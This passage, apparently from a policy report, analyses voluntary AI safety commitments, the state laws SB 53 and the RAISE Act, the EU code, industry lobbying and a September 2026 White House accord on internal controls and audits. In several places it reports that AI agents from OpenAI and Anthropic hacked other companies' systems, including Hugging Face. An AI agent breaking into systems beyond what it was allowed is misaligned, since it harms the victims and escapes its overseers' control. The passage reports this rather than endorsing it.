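That gives a fulfilment rate of 60%, or 55% if xAI counts as a miss because it didn't finish its framework until August 2025. Twenty companies are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is close to the 61% of firms that visibly met their 2020 climate targets. Both promises had a deadline, and nobody could punish a company for missing it.

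The rate covers only the promise to publish. The most demanding commitment the companies signed was to stop, and several frameworks were vague about when they would do so. A company could meet the deadline by publishing a document with almost no detail about stopping.

### From company policy to law

California was the first American state to make the frameworks compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In the act's findings, the legislature described publishing frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, but found that not every developer reported enough to protect the public. These findings are about the clearest evidence that a voluntary first commitment on AI helped shape a law.

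New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that sell general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how to meet those duties. The code's safety and security chapter is the only one that resembles the company frameworks, and it applies only to the most powerful models.

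| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies | Signatories with the most powerful models |
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Write it, follow it and give it to the regulator |
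| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Going ahead with a risky model | No ban | No ban | Only if the company finds the risks acceptable |
| Enforced by | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

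All three adopted the basic structure of the company frameworks. A developer must state which capabilities would be dangerous, how it will test for them, how it will protect the weights and who inside the company is responsible. SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, which Anthropic's own policy did not fully address until a month later.

Legislators added several requirements that companies had not offered. Developers must report serious incidents to the authorities. California protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and it forbids developers to make misleading statements about those dangers or about how well they follow their own frameworks. The European code generally requires signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators.

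The two American laws left out the promise to stop. New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was removed during negotiations with Governor Hochul. Neither state sets a minimum standard for safeguards or requires an independent audit. The European code comes closest to what the companies promised in Seoul, since signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and the Commission can challenge that judgment.

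### How the law enforces a promise that the company can edit

If a developer's framework promises two outside tests before each release and the developer releases a model after only one, California's attorney general can now go to court. Before 2026, critics could only complain. But the law lets the developer rewrite its framework before the release to require only one test, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

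Such a law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, just as deception law gives them a reason to write vague privacy policies. In an early dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. More precise wording would have settled the question, though possibly against OpenAI.

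The law might encourage companies to withdraw their boldest promises. Platforms abandoned many of their European disinformation commitments shortly before auditors could examine them, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic probably did not need to do so for legal reasons, however, because it had already published a separate document to comply with SB 53 and described its older policy as voluntary. Keeping two documents lets a company limit what the law covers, by putting its enforceable duties in one and its larger ambitions in the other.

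The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, and trivial for the largest developers. Bad publicity and lawsuits may matter more. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action in California after one of its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs accuse the company of violating the state's computer access law, which suggests that older laws can apply to AI companies too.

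### What the companies lobbied for

The companies that made voluntary promises disagreed on whether those promises should become law. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and let the state sue over severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. Anthropic asked for a narrower bill, got many of the changes it wanted, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed the much milder SB 53 exactly a year later.

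Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The endorsement fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, since SB 53 required little that Anthropic had not already done. Anthropic's efforts to narrow SB 1047, a stricter bill, also fit the theory.

In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The request had a reasonable argument behind it, since a company that answers to several regulators may spend its time on paperwork instead of safety. But a federal agreement can be voluntary, so a company could have avoided a state law by signing something that nobody could enforce.

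In Europe, Meta refused to sign the code, complaining that it went further than the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Most other leading Western developers, including Mistral, signed all of it. Mistral's chief executive had just joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act.

Much of the American fight has been about whether states should regulate AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million into a political group that wants one light set of federal rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to a political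 committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, they agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but not on how large a role the federal government should play. In September Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman all said that AI development needed to slow down. The proposals depended on companies cooperating and, to some extent, on government rules, according to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. This is a real change from 2024, when OpenAI and Google fought SB 1047, but supporting a law in general is easier than supporting a particular bill with penalties.

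### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of voluntary commitments at the White House. Some accounts call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI.

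The companies were under pressure to act. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

The accord has four voluntary steps, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Press accounts describe the following duties:

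- Each company will have robust internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems.
- The staff who oversee those controls will have enough power to do so.
- An independent external auditor will assess whether the controls work.
- A committee of the company's board will review the reports from internal and external auditors.

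No one announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies understood they had to police themselves.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, later 16 | 6 |
| Subjects | Eight, from red-teaming to climate change | Four, all about control and oversight |
| Outside checks | Outside red-teamers and bug bounties | An independent auditor |
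| Role for the board | None specified | A committee to review audits |
| Penalties | None | None |
| Relation to law | To last until regulations take over | Possible laws "over time" |

The new accord covers less than the old one but is more demanding within its scope. An auditor can check whether a company routinely deals with the kind of flaws that an outsider might find by attacking its model. The accord also focuses on a known weakness, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had nothing on internal audit.

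xAI's signature is worth having because the company did not sign in 2023 and the Future of Life Institute's graders ranked it seventh of nine companies. But Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, are not among the six signatories. Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the companies already take some of the steps in some form or had promised them before. Part of the accord may therefore change nothing.

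An audit's value depends on things such as who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether anyone outside the company reads the report. An auditor that a company hires and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient. The advertising industry's opt-out scheme also used an outside organisation, to handle complaints, and that organisation's public reports dwindled until it published none.

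The accord has no penalties, but the FTC could still treat it as deception if a company publicly claims to follow the accord and doesn't. It once did so with Google's false claim to follow a voluntary advertising code. But Duball noted that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

### A first step, or a substitute for a law?

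On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would keep trying.

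The timing doesn't support the conclusion that the accord killed the bill. Congress was stuck before the accord existed, so the accord could at most have helped to keep it stuck. Trump did not publish the accord's text until late that day, and bipartisan talks on a Senate safety bill had already stalled by that morning, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Two weeks earlier, the Senate had blocked a similar request from a Republican, John Kennedy, for his AI Emergency Button Act, as reported in The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Requests for unanimous consent on disputed subjects usually fail anyway, because a single senator can stop them.

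Some evidence supports reading the accord as a first step. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. If auditors spend a year working out how to examine an AI company, legislators who want to require audits will have methods to copy, as California's legislators had with the frameworks.

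Not all supporters of the accord want it to lead to a law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways, but one towards a standard for self-regulation. On that view, the accord could succeed completely without leading to a law.

The main reason to read the accord as a substitute for legislation is the president's position. On the day he signed, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technological progress and the lack of agreement had made the House's earlier legislative proposals obsolete. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, responded that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers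 could reduce the risks. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation. The 2023 commitments had the same role, and three years later there was still no comparable federal law to replace them.

The pre-emption model describes this situation fairly well. Most of the leading American developers took a modest step together when public concern was high and an election was five weeks away. A good test would be to repeat the Reuters/Ipsos questions and see whether people who have heard of the accord worry less than those who haven't. If the model is right, they should, but one voluntary agreement may have little effect on opinion while AI agents are still breaking into other companies' computers.

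Trump had also said he was considering a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Senior officials can put a lot of informal pressure on a company that wants government contracts or export licences. But they can stop whenever their priorities change, and the accord doesn't let them fine a company that skips an audit.

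For now, the view that promises substitute for laws seems closer to the truth at the federal level, because the president, who would have to sign any law, has presented self-policing as the alternative. It fits the states much less well. The accord did not release the companies from SB 53, which was already in force when they signed, or from the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Congress could still do that. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a separate bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets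 in January 2027 will lapse.

The override matters more than the accord to companies' obligations. If Congress replaced the state laws with a duty of care and a power to block releases, those obligations would be much stricter than anything the companies promised in 2023. If it passed the override and dropped the rest in negotiation, developers in California would go from a framework that the attorney general can enforce to an agreement that is only morally binding.
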